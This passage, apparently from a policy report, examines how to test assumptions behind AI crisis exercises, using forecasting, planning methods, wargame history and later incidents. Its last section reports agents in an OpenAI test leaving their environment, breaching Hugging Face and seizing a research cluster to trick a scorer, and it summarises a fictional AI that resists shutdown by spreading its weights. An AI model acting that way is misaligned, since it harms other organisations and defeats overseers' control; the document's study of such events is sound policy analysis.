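Viral Uplift, the pandemic exercise that Shenk and colleagues describe, assumes that AI helps people create dangerous viruses. To check this assumption, a board first has to decide whom the AI is helping, because enabling a novice to do laboratory work is quite different from enabling a skilled, well-funded team to make something new.

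In a randomised trial, researchers tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people the same tasks and let one group use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the work, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

The trial is good evidence that these models did not make laboratory work easy for beginners, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

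For skilled groups, the nearest evidence is in system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The developer's own judgements deserve less weight than an independent trial would, but they concern a much newer model.

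The virus in Viral Uplift is AI-generated, so the novices' trial provides little evidence about the scenario. The threshold for novel weapons is closer to what the exercise assumes, and according to Anthropic, a leading model had not reached it by mid-2026. The scenario is set 18 months later, so a board could call the assumption unproven but not far-fetched. The board should also ask whether the model in the scenario has safeguards, since Anthropic's warning is about a version without them.

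### Asking experts and forecasters

When no test measures anything close to the assumed capability, organisers have to ask experts. Structured expert elicitation limits the influence of the most senior or talkative person. The organisers write a question that will have a clear answer, and each expert privately gives a probability or a range, with reasons. The organisers then circulate the reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War, the sharing and revising can continue for several rounds.

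The organisers can combine the experts' final answers by taking the median. They can also include test questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them, regardless of seniority. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time is overconfident.

A forecasting panel builds a track record by answering many dated questions over months or years. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. A single score is weak evidence of skill, but an average over a hundred questions can separate good forecasters from bad ones.

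The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

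The AI Futures Project expects far faster progress. Its original chart for *AI 2027*, which Naam discusses, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. In April 2026 the group estimated that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different abilities. The Institute's panel was asked about an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the chart covers only software. An AI could do a year's programming in 2027 and still be a poor negotiator in 2040. The forecasts also use different methods. The panel's figure summarises many people's judgements, whereas the AI Futures Project extends a measured trend and adds assumptions about how AI will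 speed up research.

The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. For a question that resembles a benchmark, an organiser should therefore expect the event sooner than the panel does. If models had typically reached a score in half the time the panel expected, a three-year forecast for a similar score would become 18 months. Applying the same correction to the 2050 date would be hard to defend, because benchmark scores have run well ahead of performance in real work.

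People close to AI research can also underestimate how much AI speeds it up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, but then estimated a factor of about two.

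These forecasts concern other events, so RAND can't use them to determine whether agents could spread through infrastructure within 18 months. RAND would do better to ask a panel of forecasters directly, with a question such as whether, by a given date, an agent will keep copies of itself running for seven days on at least 100 machines in a realistic test network while professionals try to remove them. This question is specific enough that forecasters would agree on what counts as a yes, even though they might disagree about the probability.

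### Possible, plausible and probable

An assumption is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if somebody can describe how it might come about from the present, with some evidence for each step. It is probable if it is more likely than not. The evidence above shows that a large outbreak of uncontrolled agents within 18 months is plausible, but not that it is probable. Organisers often defend a scenario as plausible, and readers may think this means they should expect it.

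Adding vivid detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because each extra condition rules out some of the ways it could have come true. But detail can make the scenario more convincing by supplying a cause. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. One group judged the probability of a break for any reason, and another judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave the higher probability.

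The probabilities in this example, for a scenario like Robot Insurgency, are invented. There might be a 20% chance that agents will be able to spread on their own by the scenario's date. If they can, there might be a 30% chance that people lose control of some, and then a 20% chance that those agents attack physical systems. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2%. If the scenario also requires the first deaths to be in Los Angeles, and that has a 5% chance, the probability falls to 0.06%.

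The government would need nearly the same plans if the attack began in Houston, so 1.2% is the relevant figure. Organisers should ask experts about the parts of the scenario that the requirements depend on. Organisers can keep the city and the death toll to help players picture the crisis, and tell the players afterwards that these details were only illustrative.

### When an improbable assumption is worth an exercise

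Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a loss of control over AI might happen. They chose it for an exercise anyway because people often describe the potential harm as very large. This is a sound reason if preparing takes few resources relative to the harm it could prevent.

Suppose the attack would cause $100 billion in damage. An exercise costs $50,000, and the resulting playbook costs $5 million to write and maintain. If the playbook would reduce the damage by 1%, it would save $1 billion in an attack, so the spending is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%. At 1.2%, the government should pay for it, but an official who used the 0.06% chance of an attack that begins in Los Angeles would wrongly turn it down.

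The same scenario would not justify all of the players' requests. If backup systems cost $20 billion and would halve the damage from an attack, they would save $50 billion when one occurred. On those figures alone, they are worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 40%. They might still be worth buying if they also protected against storms and ordinary cyberattacks, but then the case for them should include those events.

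Anyone can use this reasoning to justify preparing for almost anything by imagining a large enough loss. If the attack would cost $100 trillion, the playbook would be worth writing even at a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and nobody can tell such a probability from one a hundred times smaller. Officials also have little time for exercises, so an organiser should compare the scenario with other severe ones and prefer those for which somebody can give evidence at each step. A pandemic or an attack by a hostile state may be a better use of the time.

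## Changing the assumptions to see which conclusions survive

Measurements and forecasts leave many assumptions about future AI unsettled. An exercise organiser can still find out which assumptions matter by changing one and checking whether the players ask for the same things. If officials want backup systems for hospitals whether AI agents spread in a day or a month, the organiser can recommend the backups without knowing how fast real agents would spread.

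### Planning with and without a card

Canada's technology game makes this comparison in its second part, after the participants have written their cards. Adlakha-Hutcheon, in *MAD Beyond Defence*, explains the procedure. A Blue team and a Red team, made up mostly of officers, each plan a response to the same future crisis. They then learn the other side's plan, receive cards and revise their own. The analysts define a card's potential for causing disruption as a difference:

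potential for disruption = plan with card − plan without card

This is subtraction only in a loose sense, because plans aren't numbers. An organiser who wants a numerical result has to choose a measure before the exercise starts, such as how many of 600 water utilities the plan would keep running.

Defence R&D Canada tried an early version at Suffield in March 2010, with eight officers and two scientific advisers. *Disruptive Technology Assessment Game* (Bogner, 2010) reposts the agency's internal news item about the trial. The teams planned, confronted each other, received four cards and confronted each other again. According to the item, the cards forced both teams to refocus their plans, but it doesn't describe the effect of any single card.

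Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues wrote their report on the 47 Ottawa cards before the second part took place, and *MAD Beyond Defence* has no results for those cards either. It does give one result from a later game, in which cards about exploiting or suppressing constant electronic surveillance, and about shaping behaviour through social media, were judged potentially disruptive. The paper doesn't describe how the plans changed, so readers can't check this judgement.

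The comparison also has a flaw, because the teams learn their opponent's plan at about the same time as they receive the cards. To measure a card's effect, an organiser needs a second team that revises its plan without one. Suppose a team's first plan keeps 300 utilities running, and its revised plan, with a card for an AI that repairs software, keeps 420 running. If the team without a card goes from 300 to 380, then about 80 of the first team's 120 extra utilities probably came from having a second attempt and knowing what the opponent would do, and about 40 came from the card.

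Even with a second team, the comparison can't show that anyone could build the system described on the card. Experts also remove cards they consider implausible before the second part, so their judgment limits what the players can test.

The players' countermoves may be more useful for finding requirements. Analysts draw each exchange as a tree and mark a gap wherever a team can't counter the other side's last move. In one example, Blue could counter a card called Brain Seizure but not one called Burn Storm, which suggested a weakness in Blue's defences. A gap might also reflect the limits of the players' knowledge, since a team of infantry officers could fail to counter an AI agent that a network engineer would know how to stop.

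### Replaying a scenario with one change

An organiser can also run the exercise again with a different assumption. A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises described opposite endings. In the first game, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected it to be in real life. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent country, and the AIs won easily.

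The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. Even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid to oppose the United States by supporting China's counterproposal. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about losing control of AI. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Another person involved thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try again.

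This is one player's account of a single run of each version. The AI's goals came from a random draw, so the two games may have differed in those goals as well as in which country was cautious. Even if the choice of country made no difference and the humans had an even chance of winning each game, they would still win the first and lose the second a quarter of the time.

A few more runs would help a lot, provided the organisers gave the AI the same goals each time. Suppose they ran each version three times and the humans won only the three games with a cautious United States. If the version made no difference, three wins in six games would all fall in the cautious version only one time in 20. The organisers could also check the explanation without running another game, by asking diplomats whether countries like Brazil would really refuse to support a Chinese counterproposal.

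Writers can change a scenario's assumptions and retell it without players. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells *AI 2027* with two main changes. The leading American company, OpenBrain, now has two rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. The story keeps the original dates because changing too many variables at once would make the analysis less clear. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important.

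The retelling is a useful test of the government's power over a developer. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the new story, the President orders the company to shut Agent-4 down, but it has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. It later spreads its weights around the world, so no order to OpenBrain can shut down every copy.

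The order seems to fail because Agent-4 resists, not because OpenBrain has rivals. To separate the two causes, the writers would need two more stories, one in which OpenBrain has rivals but the AI accepts shutdown, and one in which the AI resists but OpenBrain has no rivals. All four stories would still reflect what the same writers think would happen.

### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

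Replaying an exercise to test every assumption would take too long, so an organiser needs a way to choose which ones to test. RAND developed one, assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning for the future that current trends made most likely. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that no single future is very likely in such uncertain times. They therefore start from an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work.

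The planners first list the plan's assumptions and pick out two kinds. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would change the plan significantly. A vulnerable assumption is one that a plausible event could break within the period the plan covers. For any assumption that is both, the planners then define:

- signposts, which are observable events that show the assumption is failing
- shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold
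- hedging actions, which prepare for its failure

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains shaping and hedging actions with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

A government might plan to stop an AI-enabled cyberattack by ordering the model's developer to cut off the attackers. At least three assumptions in this plan are both load-bearing and vulnerable:

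| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer can run the model | Open-weight models come within six months of it on independent cyber tests | Help the developer protect its weights from theft | Fund teams that repair vulnerable networks |
| Officials can tell which model the attackers are using | Investigators fail to identify the model in a staged attack | Require developers to keep records of use | Set up a way to contact every large developer at once |
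| The developer will obey the order | The leading model comes from a foreign company | Agree on emergency procedures with that company's government | Prepare to disconnect utilities from the service |

A signpost has to appear early enough for someone to act on it. Suppose the repair teams take a year to recruit and the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months. The horizon will double three times during that year, so the government should start recruiting when agents reach an eighth of the dangerous level. If officials worry about agents with a 160-hour horizon, the signpost belongs at 20 hours.

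Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and should not come from someone's attempt to mislead. A developer's own statement that nobody has stolen its weights would therefore be a poor signpost.

The evidence that the method works is mostly examples. In late 2000, Dewar's team noticed that a manufacturing company's plans depended on continued economic growth, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one. Dewar admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count. The 1993 report instead proposes judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful and still be wrong.

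The method is also less useful for plans with no limit on resources. Dewar and colleagues found that such plans reveal few of the assumptions behind difficult choices. A list of everything the players wished for would have this problem, which is another reason to give them a budget.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Dewar's planners have to think of the event that breaks an assumption, whereas analysts who use robust decision making search for it with a computer. They simulate how a plan performs in thousands of possible futures, without first deciding which are likely, and then look for what the failures have in common. They can change the plan and search again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* mentions a study that used the method to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

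The spreading agents from earlier sections are simple enough to show how this works. Suppose an attribution team needs 24 hours to identify the agents, responders need another 24 to remove them, and the plan fails if there are more than 1,000 copies by then. There are 100 copies at the start. Every six hours each copy attacks one network and succeeds with probability *s*, and defenders then delete a share *d* of all copies. After 48 hours, or eight periods, the number of copies is:

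100 × [(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*)]⁸

An analyst could try every whole percentage for *s* from 1 to 100 and for *d* from 0 to 50, which gives 5,100 futures. The plan fails in about a quarter of them. In every failure, the agents succeed in at least 34% of their attacks and the defenders delete at most 33% of the copies in each period.

The search can also show which improvement would help most. If the agents succeed half the time and nobody deletes any copies, there will be about 2,560 copies after 48 hours. Cutting attribution time to 12 hours would reduce this to about 1,140, which is still too many. Deleting 15% of the copies every six hours would keep the number below 700, even without faster attribution. A government facing such agents would do better to spend any additional money on routine defence, unless faster attribution were much cheaper.

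The plan fails in a quarter of the futures, but that share depends on the ranges the analyst chose, and real attacks may cluster in one part of those ranges, so it isn't the plan's probability of failing. The search also covers only what the formula contains, so it can't find a future in which the agents hide for a month before they spread. No formula can predict whether a cabinet would act on the team's answer. An organiser could set the next exercise in one of the failing futures to see what officials do.

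### Writing a story in which the policy works

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test called scenario scrutiny, which needs neither players nor software. Users choose a policy and try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* treats a plausible story as a minimum standard, so having one isn't enough to justify adopting the policy.

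The group found a problem in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could program better than any person. While writing the story, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology needed did not exist. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed its current policy priorities.

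A story can also show that a policy is aimed at the wrong problem. Suppose OpenBrain suspects that its best AI is misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. A law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause does little to resolve this. The law might matter a great deal in a story where criminals misuse a model and the courts still function. A supporter of the law would then have to say how likely that story is and how far it departs from their usual picture of the future.

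The test can improve Robot Insurgency's call for attribution. In the scenario, a team reports within 24 hours that an uncontrolled AI agent carried out the attack, and the President asks China to help lock down networks. But Chinese officials might suspect that the United States had released the agent or wanted an excuse to inspect their data centres. They would want evidence, and the American team's best evidence might be secret. So the government also needs a way to share proof that a rival would accept. Testing only the team's speed and accuracy would not reveal that need.

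One reader of the proposal objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which every country follows its interests could be misleading. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always follow their interests, but wants writers to give a reason when they don't. This is a fair reply for a published story, but officials who use the test would be wise to write a second version in which one important leader behaves badly for no good reason.

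According to the project, the biggest risk may be that writers become too attached to the one future they have worked out in detail. The project responds by writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and favoring policies that work in most of them.

### Three requirements in eight futures

An organiser can do this on a small scale by varying three assumptions: whether AI capability grows fast or slowly, whether the weights of the best models are open or closed, and whether the government knows who is attacking. The combinations give eight futures. The requirements are a team that can attribute attacks, backup systems for infrastructure, and legal control over one leading developer.

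The scenarios should not already include the measures the organiser wants to test. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, therefore leaves out all policy interventions.

The marks in the table rest on a few judgements. Attribution helps only if the attacker is unknown, and it helps less when capability grows fast, because the team's methods go out of date. Backups help against any attacker but take years to build, so if capability grows fast, an attack may come before they are finished. Control over a developer helps only if the weights are closed, as the second turn of the FlowGPT exercise showed. It helps less if the attacker is unknown, because officials may not know which accounts to close.

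| Growth | Weights | Attacker | Attribution | Backups | Control over one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Closed | Known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slow | Closed | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Slow | Open | Known | No | Yes | No |
| Slow | Open | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast | Closed | Known | No | Partly | Yes |
| Fast | Closed | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Fast | Open | Known | No | Partly | No |
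| Fast | Open | Unknown | Partly | Partly | No |

Backups are the only requirement that helps in all eight futures, so they resemble one of RAND's no-regret actions, but they could still cost too much to be worth buying. In the two futures where the weights are open and the attacker is known, neither of the other two requirements helps.

Attribution and control over a developer each help in four futures, but they aren't necessarily equally valuable. If there is an 80% chance that the attacker is unknown and an 80% chance that the weights are open, attribution has an 80% chance of helping, while control has only a 20% chance.

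Some marks are open to dispute. For example, a lawyer might argue that attribution is still useful when everyone knows the attacker, because a court needs proof. The organiser could ask two people to fill in the table separately, then hold exercises in the futures where their marks differ.

An organiser with time for only four futures can choose them so that every pair of settings appears exactly once: slow-closed-unknown, slow-open-known, fast-closed-known and fast-open-unknown. This halves the work but can produce false patterns. In these four futures, control over a developer gets a "yes" and a "no" when growth is fast, and a "partly" and a "no" when it is slow. It seems to work better under fast growth, although growth makes no difference to it in the full table. The apparent difference arises because the attacker is known in the fast closed-weight future and unknown in the slow one.

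### Blind spots that every variant shares

The eight futures share many features because one person chose the three assumptions. In all of them, somebody attacks infrastructure, officials can still trust their own communications, and the AI doesn't persuade anyone. If one of these shared features is wrong, a requirement could pass in every future and still fail in a real crisis. Robust decision making has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its thousands of futures come from one formula and contain only what the formula's author included.

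Using two independent design teams partly remedies this. The organiser gives each team the policy question but not the scenario, and each team lists the assumptions that the conclusions depend on before seeing the other's list. The overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many assumptions both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 12 assumptions, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions. If it also found about half of all the assumptions, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The two lists contain 16 different assumptions, so both teams missed about four.

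This estimate is too low if the teams think alike, because they will find the same assumptions and miss the same ones. The two Purple teams in Ottawa produced very similar cards, and their lists of assumptions might have overlapped just as much. Teams that work on AI scenarios are often connected too. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations' scenario set, includes futures in which AI capabilities plateau, while the AI Futures Project's retelling of *AI 2027* keeps the original's rapid progress. But the retelling's acknowledgements include thanks to a "Daan Jujin" for feedback, almost certainly the Daan Juijn who helped write the Centre's scenarios.

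An organiser who wants a more independent team could recruit people who run power stations, insure factories or negotiate with trade unions, and one AI researcher to answer technical questions. People from these fields may propose a few things that AI cannot do, but they are more likely to notice, for instance, that backup generators and water pumps depend on the same fuel supplier.

An easier option is to show the finished list to someone new. Dewar recommends presenting it as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages the reader to add one that seems obvious. He reports that planners have found some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way.

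## Comparing past exercises with what happened later

By October 2026, some of the dates assumed in AI exercises had passed, so organisers could start comparing their scenarios with what had happened. Such comparisons can reveal something that all the designers overlooked. An exercise can be useful even if its scenario never comes true, so a fair comparison covers its requirements as well as its assumptions.

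### Rules for a fair comparison

A single mark for a whole scenario doesn't show which of its assumptions held. Besides capability and deployment, a scenario makes assumptions about behaviour, which is what the AI system and the people around it choose to do. Robot Insurgency assumes that agents can break into control systems (capability), that those systems are within their reach (deployment) and that the agents attack without orders (behaviour).

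The grader should also fix the criteria before looking at the outcome. They should be specific enough to fail, such as "by March 2026, agents that nobody directs disable physical equipment in at least two countries", because almost any outcome would fit "AI agents cause a serious incident". Dates can be ambiguous too. Smith and colleagues began their sessions in spring 2025 and describe the exercises as set 12 to 18 months ahead, which would mean spring to autumn 2026, but their summary of Robot Insurgency sets the first turn in late 2025 to early 2026. An incident in July 2026 would be on time by the first description and months late by the second, so a grader who chose between them afterwards could decide whether to count it as on time.

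Misses matter as much as hits, especially when an organiser has many scenarios, because each extra scenario raises the chance that at least one will resemble a real event. Girven counted nine in RAND's series. If each had an independent 20% chance of resembling some real event within two years, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 61%. A grader should therefore list all nine, including those that resembled nothing. It also helps to list the period's serious AI incidents and check which ones no scenario anticipated.

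Correctly predicting something that everybody expected is only weak evidence that a forecaster's view is better than others. Suppose an organiser gave a 60% chance to an AI-driven break-in at a company by mid-2026, and a sceptic gave it 50%. If the break-in happens, the odds that the organiser's view is the better one rise by a factor of only 1.2. If the sceptic had given it 10%, they would rise by a factor of six.

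Hindsight makes these comparisons harder, because people who know an outcome tend to find it more predictable than they would have beforehand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described the intrusion into its systems as matching an attack scenario the industry had been forecasting. One of the people who later investigated the intrusion wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions are reasonable, since an expert can expect AI agents to attack companies and still be surprised by how they do it. A grader can limit the effect of hindsight by relying on documents from before the event, or by having someone who doesn't know the outcome write the criteria.

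Finally, a scenario can look wrong because the exercise succeeded. If a government rehearses a crisis, fixes the weakness it finds and thereby prevents the crisis, a grader who looks only at events will count the scenario as wrong. The grader should also record what people changed because of the exercise.

### Wargames that were wrong and useful

Military wargames have a much longer record than AI exercises. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) examined declassified games from 1896 onwards and concluded that most made many flawed assumptions about future conflicts. He still considers wargames invaluable because they let people practise making decisions under pressure and learn what information those decisions need.

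The best-known success is the US Naval War College between the world wars. In 1950 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that its games had covered the war with Japan so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Curry compared the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with the war itself:

| 1936 rules and scenarios | Pacific war, 1941–45 |
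|---|---|
| A decisive battle between the largest warships | Many smaller actions, dominated by air power |
| Gun battles mostly by day | Gun battles mostly by night, when the Japanese fought well |
| Central command of the fleet | Local decisions, because torpedo hits could change a battle in moments |
| Aircraft in a minor role | Aircraft in a major role |
| No convoys | Convoys important |
| No Long Lance torpedo | Japanese cruisers and destroyers used it to great effect |

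Nimitz and Curry could both be right. Nimitz was describing many years of games, played by many people in many different ways, while Curry's table covers the rules and scenarios of a single year. With so many games, almost any event of the war would have appeared in at least one, so Nimitz's remark is weak evidence that the college knew which kind of war to expect. RAND's nine scenarios have the same problem on a smaller scale. Nimitz was also praising the college in a speech to the college, five years after winning the war.

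Curry warns against judging the games by their rules alone. Designers had to write rules for battles they thought unlikely and sometimes chose unlikely scenarios to force officers to improvise. The rules for aircraft may also explain why aircraft played a minor role. Ambler and colleagues recount that Admiral King considered those rules partly a matter of opinion.

The errors in the table also have different causes. The US Navy did not realise until 1943 that the Long Lance had a range of about 20 kilometres, and it had blamed submarines for some of the hits on its cruisers. The college could not have written a rule for a weapon it didn't know about, but it did know about convoys, which American warships had escorted in the First World War. Anyone grading an AI exercise should likewise distinguish a capability that nobody had reason to expect from a familiar problem that the designers left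 out.

Comparing games with one another can reveal some errors without a war to test them. Curry compared the rules of several Cold War games for the same event, a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain tank from 750 metres. The chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain was 96% in one game, 69% in another, 50% in a third and 6% in a fourth. The 96% is for a single shot and the other figures are for turns of 30 or 40 seconds, which makes the disagreement worse, because a crew with more time should have a better chance. At most one of these figures can have been close to the truth. Organisers of AI exercises could compare their assumptions in the same way, for example how often an agent's attempt to break into a network succeeds.

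Curry also mentions a hobby game from the 1930s whose players found that three British cruisers could fight a German pocket battleship to a standstill. Professionals thought the cruisers might be lost, but the game's result matched the real battle in 1939. Without a count of the battles that the game got wrong, it is hard to tell whether the rules were good or the players were lucky.

The date of grading can also change the result. A board game published in 2003 assumed that Russia would send about 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would immediately commit an equally large force. In 2020, after years of smaller-scale fighting in eastern Ukraine, Curry judged the game completely wrong about the scale of the war. In February 2022 Russia invaded with at least 150,000 troops, by Western governments' estimates, while NATO countries sent weapons but no army. Someone grading the game later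 that year would have marked the assumption about Russia right and the one about NATO wrong.

### A pandemic exercise before COVID-19

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an influenza pandemic that begins in China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. In a draft report dated October 2019, the department listed problems including unclear roles among federal agencies, insufficient funding, and shortages of protective equipment that American manufacturers could not relieve.

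COVID-19 began in China within months of the exercise, but the virus was a coronavirus, not an influenza virus. The difference mattered for treatment and vaccines, because doctors already had influenza drugs and manufacturers knew how to make influenza vaccines. It mattered much less for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, and hospitals reported widespread shortages when the health department's inspector general surveyed 323 of them in late March 2020. The question of who should lead also came up again, and that month the government moved the lead role from the health department to its disaster agency, FEMA.

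The scenario had the wrong virus, but at least two of the gaps were real. Both concerned institutions and supplies that already existed in 2019, and neither depended much on which virus arrived.

Whether an exercise found a gap should be judged separately from whether anyone acted on it. The draft report came out only about three months before doctors confirmed the first American case. Nobody could have built mask factories in that time, although officials could have settled some of the questions about roles. The shortages in March 2020 therefore don't show that the exercise missed the problem, but we also can't infer from its accurate findings that it made the country safer.

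### Robot Insurgency and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and published its findings. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers July 7 to 13.

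| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2025 to early 2026 | July 11–13, 2026 |
| Scale | Agents spread through digital systems worldwide | About 700 agents attacked one main target |
| Harm | 26 deaths and damage to infrastructure | No reported deaths; agents took credentials and limited internal data |
| Attribution | By the government, after one week | By the two companies, nine days after the attack began |
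| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to cheat in a test |
| Evidence | Players expected to need data from network owners | Each company held part of it |

The capability assumption was partly right. According to OpenAI, the agents found previously unknown flaws, ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But the agents did not spread around the world on their own or take control of physical machinery. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and much of the attack wound down on July 12 when many of their runs ended. This outcome doesn't prove that the agents were incapable of more, since controlling physical machinery would not have helped them in the test.

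The deployment assumption fits less well. Robot Insurgency is about agents loose in the world's infrastructure, while these agents were taking a test inside their developer's research systems, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during such tests can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own figure for one kind of test, but it suggests that scenario designers should not assume that products in public use will behave just as models do in tests.

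The assumption that agents might attack without orders was right, but the agents' motive was much narrower than anything the players of Robot Insurgency feared. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks. They already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the agents had no known grievance against Hugging Face, and the developer could remove the incentive by ending the test.

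The investigators could study the motive because OpenAI had kept records of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company working from about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and describe these readers as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could redact non-public information. Their account of the motive is therefore good evidence, but not final. In Robot Insurgency nobody has such records, which is why players asked for a way to understand the agents' psychology. A designer who assumes that the motive stays unknown should explain why no developer can supply the transcripts.

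The two events differ so much in harm that counting the intrusion as a small version of the scenario would be misleading. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. If so, nothing like Robot Insurgency had happened by early 2026, and the exercise was wrong about the date in its scenario summary.

### Requests that the intrusion tested

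The players' most prominent request was for fast attribution. They had started out not knowing whether the attacker was China, terrorists or an AI agent. In the real incident, Hugging Face took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the attack with the help of AI, and knew by July 16 that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model the agents used or who was running them.

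OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the problem by comparing records. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

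This supports the players' view that the owners of affected networks would have to supply data. It also favours a partnership with AI companies over a government team working alone, but only in cases like this one, where OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened. A hostile state, or criminals using an open-weight model, would not have helped the victim by comparing credentials.

Faster attribution would have had a limited benefit. The companies were already in contact on July 17, and if they had compared their records that day, OpenAI could have stopped the test two days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face, which was over by July 13, but the agents were still at work inside OpenAI, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19.

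The players had also wanted to know whether an attack was intentional or an accident. That question later came up in practice, when Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that an OpenAI test had caused it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying afterwards that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If the incident had been between two governments, a wrong guess about intent during those five days could have been much more serious.

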